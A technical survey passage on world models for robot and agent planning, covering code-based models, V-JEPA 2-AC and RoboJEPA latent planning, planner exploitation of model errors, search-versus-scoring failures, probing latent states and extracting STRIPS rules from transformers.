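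According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), people can inspect, replay and verify a world model written as code independently of the language model that wrote it. This works well for short programs. For example, WorldCoder's Sokoban program moves a box only if the next square contains no wall and no other box. This is enough to prove that boxes that start on different squares stay on different squares, in every level and under every plan. Proofs are harder for longer programs with many interacting functions, and no procedure can settle every such question for every Python program. WorldCoder, PoE-World and EMPIRIC rely on testing their programs against recordings.

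Passing those tests is weak evidence if the language model rewrote the program until it passed. The counting argument used for SAM shows how weak. A text of 1,000 characters, at 7 bits each, has 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. To be 95% sure of rejecting every version that is wrong on more than 5% of transitions, one would need

(7000 ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.05 ≈ 97,000

random recordings. WorldCoder used 50 actions in Sokoban. The bound is far too pessimistic, because GPT-4 mostly writes sensible programs, but the recordings don't prove that it has done so.

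Testing a program on new recordings gives much better evidence of its accuracy. If a finished program correctly predicts 59 random transitions that were not used to write it, one can be 95% confident that its error rate in similar situations is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. But a planner may favor plans that depend on the remaining errors, a problem known as model exploitation. If the program wrongly lets the player fly, for example, the planner will choose flying whenever the program predicts that it is the quickest route. WorldCoder can learn from the failed plan, but a robot might break something while carrying it out.

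Reading the code can reveal errors that the tests missed, but it takes effort. The AlfWorld program that Tang and colleagues print has about 25 functions, some with nearly identical names. The function for picking things up never checks that the hand is empty. The heating action calls an empty function, although the program also contains a working version that is never used. A reader has to trace a series of function calls to find this error, but running a single heating action would have exposed it.

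PoE-World's 4,000 lines are even harder to follow. Each small program is easy to understand, but a prediction depends on the weights of all the programs that apply. EMPIRIC leaves less new code to read because the physics engine handles ordinary motion and contact.

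## Planning inside a learned video representation: V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, plans from a camera image, whereas WorldCoder and EMPIRIC plan from a list of objects that engineers supply. One neural network turns the image into a latent state, and a second predicts how that state would change if the robot's hand moved. A planner then searches for a movement whose predicted outcome resembles a photograph of the goal. Training produces the vocabulary, the rules, the numerical parameters and the grounding together. Engineers still supply the format of the actions, the measured position of the hand and the goal photographs.

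A person can interpret very little of the latent state. For one image, it is a grid of 16 × 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, or 360,448 unlabeled numbers in total. Researchers can train other networks to look for particular facts in these numbers, but the model has no entry for the position of a cup. This is normal for such systems. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 papers that build world models, mostly models that generate images or video, and found only six that offered a way for another program to query an object's state or a physical parameter.

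### Video first, then a robot

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the first network, the encoder, on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the network predicts the latent values of hidden parts of each clip from the visible parts. It therefore doesn't have to predict every pixel, including unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every clip the same numbers. To prevent this, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

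Internet video doesn't record what a robot's motors did, so the model needed a second training stage. The team froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failed attempts, and training used no labels for the task or its success. Each action is seven numbers for the change in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of its gripper. Training reduces the difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. The predictor is also trained to predict two steps ahead using its own first prediction as input, as it must when planning covers more than one step.

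### How the planner chooses one action

The robot repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states z and z_g.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of actions.
3. The predictor computes the latent state at the end of each sequence.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between that state and z_g, adding up the absolute differences of all the numbers.
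5. It shifts the centre and spread of its random draws to match the best-scoring sequences, then goes back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the final sequence and takes a new image.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a standard way of searching by sampling. Engineers call the whole loop model predictive control.

In a simple made-up example, the latent state is one number, the hand's sideways position in centimetres. The hand is at 0, the goal is at 8, and the predictor is exact. The planner draws six moves per round and keeps the best two.

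| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| centre and spread of the draws | 0 and 6 | 7 and 2 |
| moves drawn | −7, −3, 0, 2, 5, 9 | 4.5, 6, 6.8, 7.9, 8.6, 10 |
| predicted distance to the goal | 15, 11, 8, 6, 3, 1 | 3.5, 2, 1.2, 0.1, 0.6, 2 |
| best two moves | 5 and 9 | 7.9 and 8.6 |
| new centre and spread | 7 and 2 | 8.25 and 0.35 |

After two rounds the planner would move the hand 8.25 centimetres. On the real robot it drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and planned only one action ahead, which took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. Assran and colleagues limited each move to about 13 centimetres because larger moves are rare in the training data.

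The robot can tolerate some prediction errors because it takes a new image after every action. In one test the correct move was 10 centimetres sideways, but a move of about 5 centimetres scored best. If an arm covered half of the remaining distance each time, it would be within a centimetre of the target after four moves.

### Results on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. Each arm had one ordinary, uncalibrated camera. They compared the model with Octo, a network that outputs actions directly and had been trained further on Droid to imitate people. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, out of ten per task in each laboratory.

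| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| moving the hand to a position | 100 | 100 |
| grasping a cup | 65 | 15 |
| grasping a box | 25 | 0 |
| moving while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| moving while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| picking up and placing a cup | 80 | 15 |
| picking up and placing a box | 65 | 10 |

These are good results for a model that had never seen either room. Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing an object than at grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Chance could explain the difference for the cup but hardly for the box, so the grasping and pick-and-place tests probably differed in difficulty.

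The planner had more help on the longer task, where it received three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. It took four actions toward the first, ten toward the second and four toward the third. Choosing those photographs is a large part of the planning. Here a person supplied the order of the steps, whereas a STRIPS planner works out that picking comes before placing.

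The team also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, after training it further on Droid. Planning took four minutes per action, so the 18 actions for one object would take 72 minutes, compared with about five for V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Its weaker results may come partly from the search, because even at four minutes per action the planner had time to test only a tenth as many candidates as with V-JEPA 2-AC.

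V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to camera position. "Left" in the robot's coordinates can be any direction in the image, and the network has to infer which one from the image alone. Often the robot's base is out of view, and the image doesn't contain enough information to tell. The team tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all the experiments. Someone installing the system in a kitchen would have to do the same, and would get no warning from the model if they chose a bad position.

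### RoboJEPA plans from a single photograph

In October 2026 Meta published a much larger successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). They trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, about a hundred times as much data as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They used a newer version of the encoder and kept it frozen. The robot has a second camera on its wrist, and the planner receives only one photograph, of the final state. Planning a multi-step sequence takes a few seconds on several graphics cards working in parallel.

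| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π₀-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

The last two are vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into actions. They did best on the hardest task, possibly because Droid contains mostly pick-and-place recordings and rarely the word "lift". Without the intermediate photographs, RoboJEPA's planner has to discover that the hand must first go to the object, so its 27% doesn't mean it is worse than V-JEPA 2-AC, which scored 65% to 80%.

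Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Prediction error fell as computation increased, and a curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The curve levels off, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied robot data, not just larger networks.

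Looking further ahead creates a second problem, compounding error. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so a mistake carries forward and can grow. If each step increases the existing error by half and adds another 1 millimetre, the prediction is off by about 13 millimetres after five steps and 113 after ten.

The first versions of RoboJEPA trained on their own predictions for only two steps. On a simulated task in which the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The team then repeated the last phase of training with ten steps and some sharper images. After that, performance rose steadily with computation, although models below 300 million parameters still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Because the team made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the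 gain came from the extra steps.

### Model exploitation

A latent planner can exploit its model's errors, just as a planner can choose flying because a faulty program allows it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) reports an example from Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. An expert's actions had a latent cost of 4.75. The cross-entropy method reduced the cost to 4.40, but its actions moved steadily away from the expert's, and the largest was eventually 2.3 times as big as any the expert used.

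A larger search can make this worse. Suppose that all the candidates are equally good in reality and that the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with spread σ. With N candidates, the chosen one looks better than it is by roughly

σ √(2 ln N).

That is 3.0σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. The extra computation buys a more flattering prediction and no better action.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can avoid the problem altogether. Its subject is policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

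J(π) > J(π′) in reality, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model.

The main theorem shows that a model reverses the order of at least one pair of policies unless it matches their true ranking exactly or treats them all as equal. A simplified model therefore can't miss only some of the differences between policies without also reversing a preference.

For example, a robot might earn up to 10 points for taking the short route to the shelf and up to 5 for gripping wet cups firmly, in proportion to how often it does each. Its model doesn't represent wetness and gives firm grips no value. If one policy takes the short route 1 percentage point more often than another but grips wet cups firmly 10 percentage points less often, the model scores it 0.1 points higher. Its real score is 0.4 points lower, because the robot gains 0.1 from the route and loses 0.5 from the grips.

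The proof generalises this. At any policy, there is a small adjustment that raises reward fastest in the model and one that raises it fastest in reality. If the directions of these adjustments differ at any policy, some other adjustment improves that policy in the model but worsens it in reality. If they agree everywhere, the model and reality rank all policies the same way. The argument assumes a finite number of states and actions, all states reachable, and a set of policies whose probabilities can vary continuously in every direction. It still holds when the set is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones. For a finite list of policies, exploitation may be avoidable, but the paper gives a counterexample showing that this isn't always possible.

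The theorem says that a reversed pair exists. It doesn't say that a planner will find it or that the loss will matter, and the paper concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern. It therefore also works out how far ahead one can plan without a large reversal. Let each step earn between 0 and 1 point, let ε be the largest reversal one will tolerate, and let δ be the model's error, measured as the largest gap between predicted and true probabilities over all states and actions. Reversals larger than ε are impossible up to a horizon of

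H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps. With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, H is 11. To plan 101 steps ahead, the error would have to be 0.01%, a hundred times smaller.

The theorem doesn't cover V-JEPA 2-AC, because the model's latent states vary continuously. If one applied the formula anyway, a network that predicts one exact outcome would have assigned the true outcome a probability of zero whenever its prediction was even slightly wrong. Its δ would then be 1 and its safe horizon two steps. A useful guarantee would need a measure that counts a slightly wrong prediction as a small error.

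### A perfect model can fail too

Some failures remain even when the model's predictions are perfect. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so every prediction was exact. The planner imagined five steps ahead on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. At twenty steps, the planner did almost as well with a learned model, succeeding 40% of the time.

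The planner rewards getting closer to the goal within five steps, but reaching the goal sometimes requires a detour. To put a cup on a shelf, an empty hand next to the shelf first has to move away from it to get the cup. If the imagined sequence ends before the cup reaches the shelf, the planner scores the detour poorly.

Alrasheed and colleagues also measured how far away a target can be before learned models stop ranking actions usefully. At many points in expert demonstrations, they mixed the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives and checked whether the model ranked the expert's in the top tenth. When predicting five steps ahead, models built on five different encoders passed this test for targets five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range. Matching the number of predicted steps to the target's distance extended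 it to at least twenty steps. The released V-JEPA 2-AC model showed a similar decline on recordings from a different real robot. Its rankings favoured the recorded actions for targets one step ahead but were close to chance at ten.

The same tasks show what helps when the goal is distant:

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| imagining a plan once and carrying it out without looking | 23% |
| replanning from new images | 30% |
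| imagining as far as the goal | 47% |
| aiming for subgoals a few steps ahead | 76% |

The last row supports using hierarchical planners, in which an upper level picks intermediate targets and a lower level plans the movements towards them. The figure is optimistic because the subgoals came from an expert's solution of the same episode. A robot with a new task would have to find its own subgoals, possibly with a predicate-based planner like those in the earlier cases. A short-sighted model can also help select actions proposed by another model. When it chose among eight actions from a vision-language-action model, success rose from 65% to 77%.

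### Search errors and model errors

When a planner fails on a goal within its reach, either it never tried a good action or it tried one but ranked a worse one above it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguish the two by having the planner's own model score a known solution to the task. The search is at fault if the solution scores better than everything the planner tried, and the scoring is at fault if the solution scores worse than the failed plan.

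On Push-T, the cross-entropy method tried 9,000 candidates per plan using a model called DINO-WM. Of the 34 failures, 29 were search failures, meaning that the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had found it. So were 19 of 25 failures on a simulated navigation task. On Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks that Alrasheed and colleagues used, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. In one case, the model predicted that a plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

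Jia and colleagues then tested whether the prediction or the distance measure was at fault on Meta-World, and found that it was the prediction. When they applied the same distance measure to images of what really happened, a randomly chosen success scored better than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. With predicted outcomes, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The two kinds of failure need opposite fixes. A larger search found better plans for DINO-WM on Push-T. On Meta-World, planning worked better without the model. Averaging the 30 most similar stretches of recorded demonstrations and carrying out the result solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. The task alone doesn't determine the type of failure. After the researchers reduced the numerical precision of the Push-T models, most failures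 on that task became scoring failures.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* by changing only the planner. Their three models read actions in blocks of five, and in the training data the actions within a block are similar. The standard planner draws all five independently, so they largely cancel out. If each has a spread of 1, their average has a spread of 1/√5, or about 0.45, while the averages in the Push-T training data have a spread of 0.89. The planner therefore rarely tried the long, steady pushes from which the models had learned. When the team made it draw one action per block and repeat it five times, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same models and the same number of candidates.

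At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without changing the model, and a better planner might avoid more. In the navigation task with a wall, the new planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while switching to a newer predictor removed only two. Researchers who rank models by their success with one standard planner may be measuring the planner rather than the models.

This count is broader than Jia's. Yin and colleagues count a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, even when the first planner failed by exploiting a mistake in the model. Exploitation requires both a flawed model and a search that finds the flaw, so it can reasonably be attributed to either. Pham and Bera, for instance, raised average success on four simulated tasks from 77.5% to 94.8% without changing their model. Their planner starts near actions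 like those in the training data, keeps actions within permitted limits, and adds a second check on the predicted end state. It also receives a numerical description of the goal that the standard planner lacks, so the gain doesn't come only from avoiding exploitation.

### Small prediction errors and bad choices

The model with the smallest prediction error is not always the best choice for planning, even though bad predictions cause some of these failures. Suppose the latent state is one number and the goal is 10. Action A actually leads to 9 and action B to 7, so A is better.

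| | Predicted for A | Predicted for B | Error of each prediction | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | A |
| model 2 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | B |

Model 1 is far less accurate but gets the difference between the actions right. Model 2 is closer on both and chooses wrongly. (An error shared by all actions isn't always harmless. If model 1 had been 5 too high, B would have looked closer to the goal.)

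Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the errors of four kinds of model in this way on four simulated tasks. They started many action sequences from the same state and separated the error common to all of them from the error in the differences between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with another model, correcting the common part helped more on two tasks.

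In an extreme case, a model was deliberately trained without the component that keeps its latent states apart. The states collapsed, much like those of the encoder that gives every clip the same numbers. Prediction error fell ten-thousandfold, but planning success also fell on every task, so choosing the version with the lower prediction error would have meant choosing the worse planner.

*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, which measures how well a small network can learn to identify an action from the latent states before and after it. If different actions lead to indistinguishable latent states, a planner has no basis for choosing between them. On three simulated tasks, this measure tracked planning success much better than prediction error did. The latent states have to come from real images, because the predictor receives the action as an input and can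 encode it in its predictions in ways that don't correspond to anything in the world.

Researchers can measure the right error, but it still isn't easy to fix. Min and colleagues trained 72 models with various objectives meant to improve the differences between actions. Some of the differences improved, but the researchers couldn't confirm that planning improved as well.

### When the distance to the goal is wrong

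Latent distance can be a poor measure of progress even when a model's predictions are exact, as Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. If one direction of the latent space is stretched tenfold in both the encoder and the predictor, the predictions stay exact but the distances change. For example, stretching the first direction moves two goals at (1, 0) and (0, 2) from the present state to (10, 0) and (0, 2), so the second goal becomes the nearer one. Training for accurate prediction doesn't determine which of these latent spaces the model learns.

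In a simulated world of two rooms, a point just across the wall is close in the image but a long way round through the door. Sommer and Schilling trained another network to estimate how many steps remain to the goal, and used its estimate in place of latent distance. This raised the cross-entropy method's success rate on goals 100 steps away from 13% to 73% with one world model, but left it at about 50% with a second.

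The test that Jia and colleagues used on Meta-World can also reveal a bad distance measure. Min and colleagues scored real outcomes on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, and the ranking was close to useless for all five kinds of model. A better predictor alone could not have solved that task with this distance measure.

### Locating the fault in V-JEPA 2-AC

These diagnoses come almost entirely from simulations with smaller models, but they help sort the known weaknesses of V-JEPA 2-AC by cause. Its trouble with camera positions comes from learning, so searching harder through its wrong predictions would not help. Compounding error also comes from learning, and RoboJEPA's results suggest that longer practice reduces it.

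V-JEPA 2-AC needed intermediate photographs because its planner looked only one action ahead and favored actions that brought the image closer to the goal. The perfect simulator failed under similar conditions, so planning with a more accurate predictor would still require subgoals, a longer search or a measure of progress that allows for detours.

The failed grasps are harder to explain, because a success rate can't show whether the planner missed a good grasp or the model undervalued it. Jia and colleagues carried out hundreds of rejected candidates in simulation, but that would be slow on a real arm. As a faster test, a person could steer the arm through one successful grasp and have the model score those actions from the same starting image. If they score better than the planner's choice, searching more candidates may help. If they score worse, a larger search would give the planner more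 errors to exploit, so the model or the distance measure has to change first.

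## Reading what a trained world model has learned

Anyone can read the hand-written rule for pick(x), but V-JEPA 2-AC's latent state is 360,448 unlabeled numbers. Researchers have tried to interpret networks after training, and they have also built networks with named states from the start. In both cases, the reader needs to know whether the description is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

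An explanation of a model's predictions can be true of the world and still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose a network predicts that shiny cups will slip, and an engineer explains its predictions with the rule "wet cups slip". The rule is true, and it matches the network's predictions on most photographs because wet cups are usually shiny. But the network also predicts that a dry, glazed cup will slip, an error that an engineer who trusted the rule would not foresee.

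### Probing a latent state for positions

A probe is a small model that computes a known quantity, such as an object's position, from a latent state z. In a simulator the true position y is available for every image, so researchers can run many images through the encoder and fit the weights w and the constant b in

y ≈ w · z + b.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a model small enough to study this way. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics card in a few hours, and turns each image into just 192 numbers. The encoder and the predictor train together, from images and actions alone, to minimise

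‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ SIGReg(Z),

where ẑ′ is the predicted next latent state and z′ the one the encoder computes from the next image. The second term keeps the latent states from collapsing into one by pushing those in each batch, Z, towards a bell curve in every direction. Neither term refers to objects or positions, so if the latent state contains them, it is because they help with prediction.

Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, probed LeWorldModel and their own model, LeWAM, which is about the same size and also learns to predict the actions in its training data. They fitted linear probes to 4,000 images and tested them on 1,000 others. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. If a block's position varies by about 10 centimetres, an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 2.2 centimetres, and an R² of 0.60 leaves 6.3.

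| Simulated task | Objects, LeWorldModel | Objects, LeWAM | Robot's own position, LeWorldModel | Robot's own position, LeWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| moving a cube | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| cube, drawer, window and buttons | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| button puzzle | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

In scenes with a single block or cube, 192 numbers encode the object's position almost completely. The low scores are harder to interpret because the information may be missing, or the encoder may store it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. When Fu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel without SIGReg, its latent states collapsed and the probes on Push-T all scored 0.00, as they should have.

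### Information the planner may not use

A high probe score shows that the latent state contains the information, but the planner might make little use of it. LeWorldModel's planner, like V-JEPA 2-AC's, selects actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of the goal image. In a made-up example, the latent state is two numbers: ten times the hand's position and one tenth of the cup's, both in centimetres. A probe can recover the cup's position exactly by multiplying the second number by ten. The goal has the hand at 0 and the cup at 10, so its latent state is (0, 1).

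| Predicted outcome | Latent state | Squared distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| hand at 0, cup still at 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| hand at 1, cup at 10 | (10, 1) | 100 |

The planner therefore leaves the cup where it is, although the probe's R² is 1.

Something similar may have happened when Fu and colleagues trained LeWAM without SIGReg. On Push-T, the probe score for the block barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but planning success fell from 97% to 72%. Part of the drop occurred because LeWAM's policy, the component that proposes actions, also got worse. But planning improved on the policy's own success rate by only 2.7 percentage points without SIGReg, down from 14.7 with it. Fu and colleagues suggest that SIGReg makes latent distance more sensitive to where the objects are.

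The two models also differ on the cube task, where both have a probe score of 0.99 for the cube. With the same kind of search, LeWAM succeeded 86% of the time and LeWorldModel 64%. This comparison is less clean because success also required the hand to end up in the right place, and LeWAM's latent state contains more about the hand. (Fu and colleagues added that requirement after finding that a robot that did nothing passed 43% of the trials.)

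Another reason for caution is that these probes read latent states computed from real images, while the planner compares predicted ones. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) probed both kinds in a grid game, using a version of LeWorldModel with a separate list of numbers for each cell. One model was trained on 3,200 games and another on 50. The probes were graded by F1 score, which is 1 when a probe neither misses anything nor reports anything that isn't there. For the two things that change during the game, the player and a door, the probe scored 1.00 on real images with both models. On states predicted 40 steps ahead, it scored 0.86 with the model trained on 3,200 games and 0.57 with the one trained on 50.

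Fu and colleagues also trained decoders, networks that turn latent states back into pictures, so that people can watch the predictions as video. On Push-T, both models' videos showed the block moving and turning correctly. On the other three tasks, LeWAM's videos showed the arm and the objects more clearly. With a physical arm, LeWAM's videos kept the object and the rough motion but lost fine detail. (The arm completed 30 of 90 trials, but the policy chose its actions without planning, so the trials don't test the world model.) Like a probe, a decoder is a separate network that the planner never uses.

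### Changing the latent state

To find out whether a model uses the information, one can change the latent state and see what happens. With a linear probe, the smallest change that moves the probe's reading by δ is

Δz = δ w / ‖w‖².

If w = (3, 4) and the cup should appear 5 centimetres further right, then Δz = 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8). The researcher adds this to the latent state and runs the predictor and the planner again. If the planned grasp also moves 5 centimetres to the right, the model uses what the probe found. If the plan stays the same, the probe may have found a copy of the position that the planner doesn't use.

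Such an experiment needs controls. If a random change of the same size moves the grasp in the same way, the first result means little. The altered state may also be unlike any that a real image produces, which would make the predictor's output hard to interpret. In a simulator, researchers can check this by moving the cup, encoding the new image and comparing the resulting plan with the one from the altered state. An unchanged plan is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the cup's position, because the network may store the position in several places and the intervention may have changed only one.

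The published tests of LeWAM don't include an intervention of this kind. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's predictions and found that a measure of surprise computed in latent space reliably detected physically implausible events. This shows that the predictions reflect some physics, but it doesn't show which of the 192 numbers they depend on.

### Extracting STRIPS rules from a transformer

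A probe for the cup's position doesn't reveal what the model predicts when the robot picks up the cup. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* describes a way to recover a whole action model from a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

The researchers trained transformers on sequences of actions from five planning domains, including block stacking and package delivery. For each action, such as stacking block A on block B, the transformer predicts whether the action is possible after the ones before it. The training data were 100,000 random sequences, mostly of up to 50 actions, with possible and impossible actions equally likely. The sequences didn't include the states between actions.

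To read what the trained network had learned, the researchers added artificial actions to the start and end of the sequences. The actions at the start set up the initial state: one makes every fact false, and others make selected facts true. The actions at the end are tests. For example, test-holding(cup) changes nothing and has holding(cup) as its only precondition, so a network that correctly predicts whether this action is possible has to keep track of whether the robot is holding the cup.

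In training, the test actions come only at the end of a sequence. After training, a program tries them after every step. In the kitchen the network's predictions might be:

| Test action | Before pick(cup) | After pick(cup) |
|---|---|---|
| test-on-table(cup) | possible | impossible |
| test-hand-empty | possible | impossible |
| test-holding(cup) | impossible | possible |

Each column is a complete state. A fact becomes a precondition of an action if it was true before at least 95% of the action's occurrences, and the most common change in each fact becomes an effect. In this example, the result is the hand-written rule for pick(cup). The 95% threshold tolerates a few wrong predictions, whereas SAM would delete a precondition after a single contrary recording. Replacing object names with variables then turns the rules for individual blocks into one rule for all of them.

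### Rules that outperform the network they came from

The researchers compared three kinds of transformer, which differ in how they combine information from earlier in the sequence. They then tested each on sequences up to four times as long as those in training, counting a sequence as correct only if every prediction in it was right. These are the results for eight blocks:

| Type of attention | Training sequences correct | Longer sequences correct | Problems solved, rules from short sequences | Problems solved, rules from long sequences |
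|---|---|---|---|---|
| stick-breaking | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| standard, sinusoidal positions | 99.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 0% |
| standard, rotary positions | 99.8% | 36.3% | 100% | 0% |

The other four domains show the same pattern. Two of the three networks failed on longer sequences despite nearly perfect training scores.

Whether the robot is holding the cup depends only on the latest action that picked it up or put it down. Stick-breaking attention is well suited to finding that action. If sⱼ is the relevance of an earlier step j, between 0 and 1, its weight is

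sⱼ × (1 − sⱼ₊₁) × (1 − sⱼ₊₂) × …,

with one factor for each step between j and the present. Suppose the robot picks up the cup at step 3 and puts it down at step 8, both with relevance 1, and no other step is relevant. Step 8 then gets a weight of 1, and step 3 gets 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The calculation works the same way after 10 steps or 200. Standard attention gives equally relevant steps equal weight, so the network has to use markers of position to tell which came last. That probably explains why it failed at positions beyond those in its training.

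The rules extracted from short sequences led to perfect plans for eight blocks, even when they came from a network that failed on long sequences. They describe the blocks correctly but not the network's behaviour on long sequences, where it makes mistakes that the rules don't reproduce. A planner can therefore use the rules as its world model without the network, but they would mislead someone trying to predict what the network will do in a long task.

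The researchers tested the rules by checking the resulting plans in the true domain, which measures whether the rules are correct. To measure whether the rules are faithful to the network, they would have had to compare the rules' predictions with the network's on the same new sequences.

The method also needed more human input than the word "extraction" suggests. People named every fact, which SIFT doesn't require, and trained the network to make predictions about each one. The test actions also improved the network, raising accuracy on longer sequences from 87% to 98.5% in one experiment with stick-breaking attention. The method can't be applied to a finished model such as V-JEPA 2-AC, which has no test actions.

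The same paper describes a second network whose rules can be read directly from its weights, without querying the network. For each fact and action, it has three numbers between 0 and 1 that represent whether the fact is a precondition, whether the action changes it, and whether the action makes it false. Rounding these numbers gives a STRIPS model. The researchers proved that with the right weights this network classifies every sequence correctly, but training often failed to find those weights. With eight blocks and the same way of describing initial states, its rules solved an average of 53% of problems, compared with 100% for those extracted from the stick-breaking network. Some of its rules used facts called p80 and p99, which had no human names because they never appeared in an initial state or a goal.

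### Naming the concepts before training

Andreoni and colleagues' method, Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWM), avoids unnamed facts by fixing the vocabulary and the rules in advance. People write the complete rules of the environment and a neural network learns only the grounding, so the method yields no new rules.

In one test environment, a player must step on a button to open a door between two rooms and cross to the other room while avoiding lava. The encoder takes an image and computes a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each concept in each cell, such as "there is lava here". The hand-written rules then compute the next state. Training uses the rules and three yes-or-no labels per game, for whether the player reached the goal, stepped on lava and opened the door, but never the true contents of any cell. For example, if a game is labelled as one where the player stepped on lava, and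 lava ends the game under the rules, then the player's last cell must contain lava.

To train a network on such rules, the researchers replace true and false with degrees of truth. An implication "if A then B" has the value

1 − A + AB.

Under one rule, if the player tries to move right and stays in place, the next cell is a wall, unless the door is there. Suppose the encoder gives the first part, the failed move, a value of 0.9 and the wall 0.2. The rule's value is then 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. Training can raise this to 1 by increasing the wall's value to 1, or by reducing the first part's value to 0, which makes the encoder find no player anywhere. Andreoni and colleagues therefore block changes to the first part of such rules. Without this block, the average F1 score across the concepts fell from 1.00 to 0.25.

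CGWM is easier to read than a probed network because the planner uses the named concepts and rules directly, so there is no separate description that could misrepresent the model. The encoder may still label a cell "lava" when it contains something else. Andreoni and colleagues checked the encoder's labels against the true contents of the cells in games not used for training. The encoder scored 1.00 after training on 200 games or more, and 0.98 after 50. Another method, NeSy-MM, received the same rules and labels but reached only 0.78 with 3,200 games, so correct rules don't guarantee that a model will name things correctly.

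The constraint caused no loss of accuracy here. The unconstrained LeWorldModel also scored 1.00 on real images, but only through a probe that had trained on the true contents of the cells. In planning, it did much worse in all but the simplest version of the two rooms:

| Task | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| two rooms with a button and a door | 100% | 37.8% |
| button, lava and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
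| sliding on ice, up to 20 actions | 100% | 69.1% |
| sliding on ice, shortest possible plan | 100% | 3.6% |

LeWorldModel had some advantages, including a reward signal at every training step and a new image after every five actions, while CGWM planned everything from the first image. But CGWM had the exact rules of the game, which LeWorldModel had to learn. The results show how valuable correct rules are, but not whether a readable model would do as well if it had to learn its rules too.

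The second row of the table also shows a practical benefit of readable rules. Neither model had trained on a door that keeps opening and closing. A person rewrote CGWM's rules for the door and the player's movement and left the encoder unchanged. LeWorldModel has no door rule that a person could rewrite, so it would have needed new training.

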